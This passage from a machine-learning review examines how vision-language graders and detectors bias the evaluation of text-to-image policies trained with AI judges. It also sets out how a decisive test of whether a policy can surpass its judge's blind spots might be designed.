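Bhatnagar's human labels show how large such errors can be. The table compares several automatic graders with human graders on the same pictures for all 398 prompts. In each pair, the first figure is for pictures that a vision-language model chose from 16 made by the untrained policy, and the second is for pictures made by the trained policy.

| Grader | Trained policy's lead | Correct pictures accepted | Wrong pictures accepted |
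|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.5 points | | |
| Detector with colour classifier | 10.8 points | 79% / 90% | 14% / 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.5 points | 95% / 95% | 35% / 19% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.5 points | 91% / 94% | 33% / 15% |
| Idefics3-8B | 3.8 points | 86% / 92% | 32% / 18% |

Qwen3-VL-8B was equally good at recognising correct pictures from both sources, but it accepted 34.7% of the wrong chosen pictures and 18.8% of the wrong trained ones. People found 70.4% of the chosen pictures and 75.9% of the trained ones correct. The shares that Qwen accepted were therefore

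$$0.95 \times 0.704 + 0.347 \times 0.296 \approx 0.77, \qquad 0.95 \times 0.759 + 0.188 \times 0.241 \approx 0.77$$

The false acceptances hide the whole difference. A model four times the size had the same fault, as did Idefics3-8B, which comes from another developer and uses a different language model.

The cause is probably the selection. A model that can't detect swapped colours can easily give the highest score among 16 pictures to one where the cube and sphere have each other's colours, and a grader with the same weakness will accept it. The trained policy's wrong pictures hadn't gone through this selection, because the policy was trained with a detector. For a policy trained on a vision-language judge, the bias would probably be reversed. Training would favour pictures that such judges wrongly accept, so a vision-language grader would overstate the policy's success.

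The detector-based grader favoured the trained policy, mostly on prompts with colours. To test whether the shared colour classifier caused this, Bhatnagar replaced it with SigLIP, a separately trained model. On colour prompts, the trained policy's lead in the share of correct pictures the grader accepted fell only from 23 to 21 points in the first round of labels, and from 23 to 13 in the second. The policy may have learned to draw colours that any classifier of this kind can read easily, so a grader with none of the judge's weights can still have the same bias.

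### Whether gains survive a second judge

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, trained policies on a vision-language model's criticism and then graded them with several other models. Their method, Hindsight Twins, uses the criticism directly instead of reducing it to a score:

1. The policy draws a picture, and Qwen3-VL-32B looks for a requirement that it fails. For "four brown monkeys", the picture might show three.
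2. The critic writes a longer description with a gap in it. One version fills the gap with what the prompt asked for ("four") and the other with what the picture shows ("three").
3. The method measures how the generator's prediction differs between the two versions. It trains the policy to make the same change when it sees only the original prompt.

The table gives scores before and after training, on prompts that the policies had not trained on.

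| Generator | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-38B | GenEval's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 33.9 → 45.3 | 50.4 → 59.2 | 73.9 → 77.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 | 35.4 → 47.9 | 67.3 → 74.1 |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 | 40.9 → 43.9 | 76.4 → 77.5 |

Every gain remains when a different grader is used. InternVL comes from a different family than the critic, so it is unlikely that the policies only learned to make pictures that Qwen models score highly. But Bhatnagar's results show that unrelated vision-language models can accept the same wrong pictures, so the smaller gains measured by the detector, 1 to 7 points, are better evidence. The gains show that learning from a fallible critic can improve composition, but not that the policy exceeded the critic in any of the three senses. Showing that would require comparing the policy with the critic's own picks or finding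 prompts on which the critic is at chance.

The study also shows that a second judge can miss what a policy has learned from the first. Li, Chen and colleagues told the critic to add warm sunset light to every description it wrote. Policies trained with two other methods, which learn from the whole description, then drew sunsets in 82% to nearly 100% of their pictures, up from under 3%. The main score doesn't penalise unrequested lighting. With Hindsight Twins, sunsets stayed at about the original rate, because both versions of the description contain the sunset, so it cancels out.

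Unsystematic errors did much less damage. When the researchers replaced half of the critic's comments with comments about other prompts, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still reached 28.4. It reached 30.9 with the original comments, up from 19.6 before training.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test needs a judge with a known blind spot for binding. For example, a researcher could look for a vision-language model that binds colours correctly for household objects but accepts correct and swapped pictures of coloured shapes equally often. The researcher would then train several copies of one generator:

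- One copy would train on household objects and shapes, with the judge scoring both.
- Another would train on shapes alone with the same judge. Any improvement in binding here could not come from what the judge knows about household objects.
- A third would train on both, with an exact program scoring the shapes. This would show how much the generator could have learned.

If swap errors on shapes fell in the first copy but not in the second, the policy would have generalized binding to shapes, where its judge fails. If they fell equally in both, the more likely cause would be the generator's existing tendency to produce correct pictures, which training alone can amplify. Each copy would need several training runs, because most of the comparisons above rely on a single trained model.

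The judge's Youden's J on correct and swapped shapes must stay near zero throughout training, so the researcher would have to measure it repeatedly on the policy's own pictures. A program like Li, Han and colleagues' shape verifier could grade the shapes. It could also check thousands of pictures from the untrained generator to measure how rarely it succeeded. People would have to grade the pictures of household objects without knowing which model drew them. With 398 prompts, Bhatnagar's human comparison was uncertain by almost 5 points either way. Halving that uncertainty would take about 1,400 to 1,600 prompts.

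To test the selection sense, the researcher should have the training judge itself choose from sets of 16, 32 and 128 pictures made by the generator before training, and report results for more than one way of breaking ties. To test the judging sense, the researcher could show the same correct and swapped pictures to the judge and the trained generator and compare their values of J. The generator can act as a judge through the noise-prediction method that Jeong and colleagues used.
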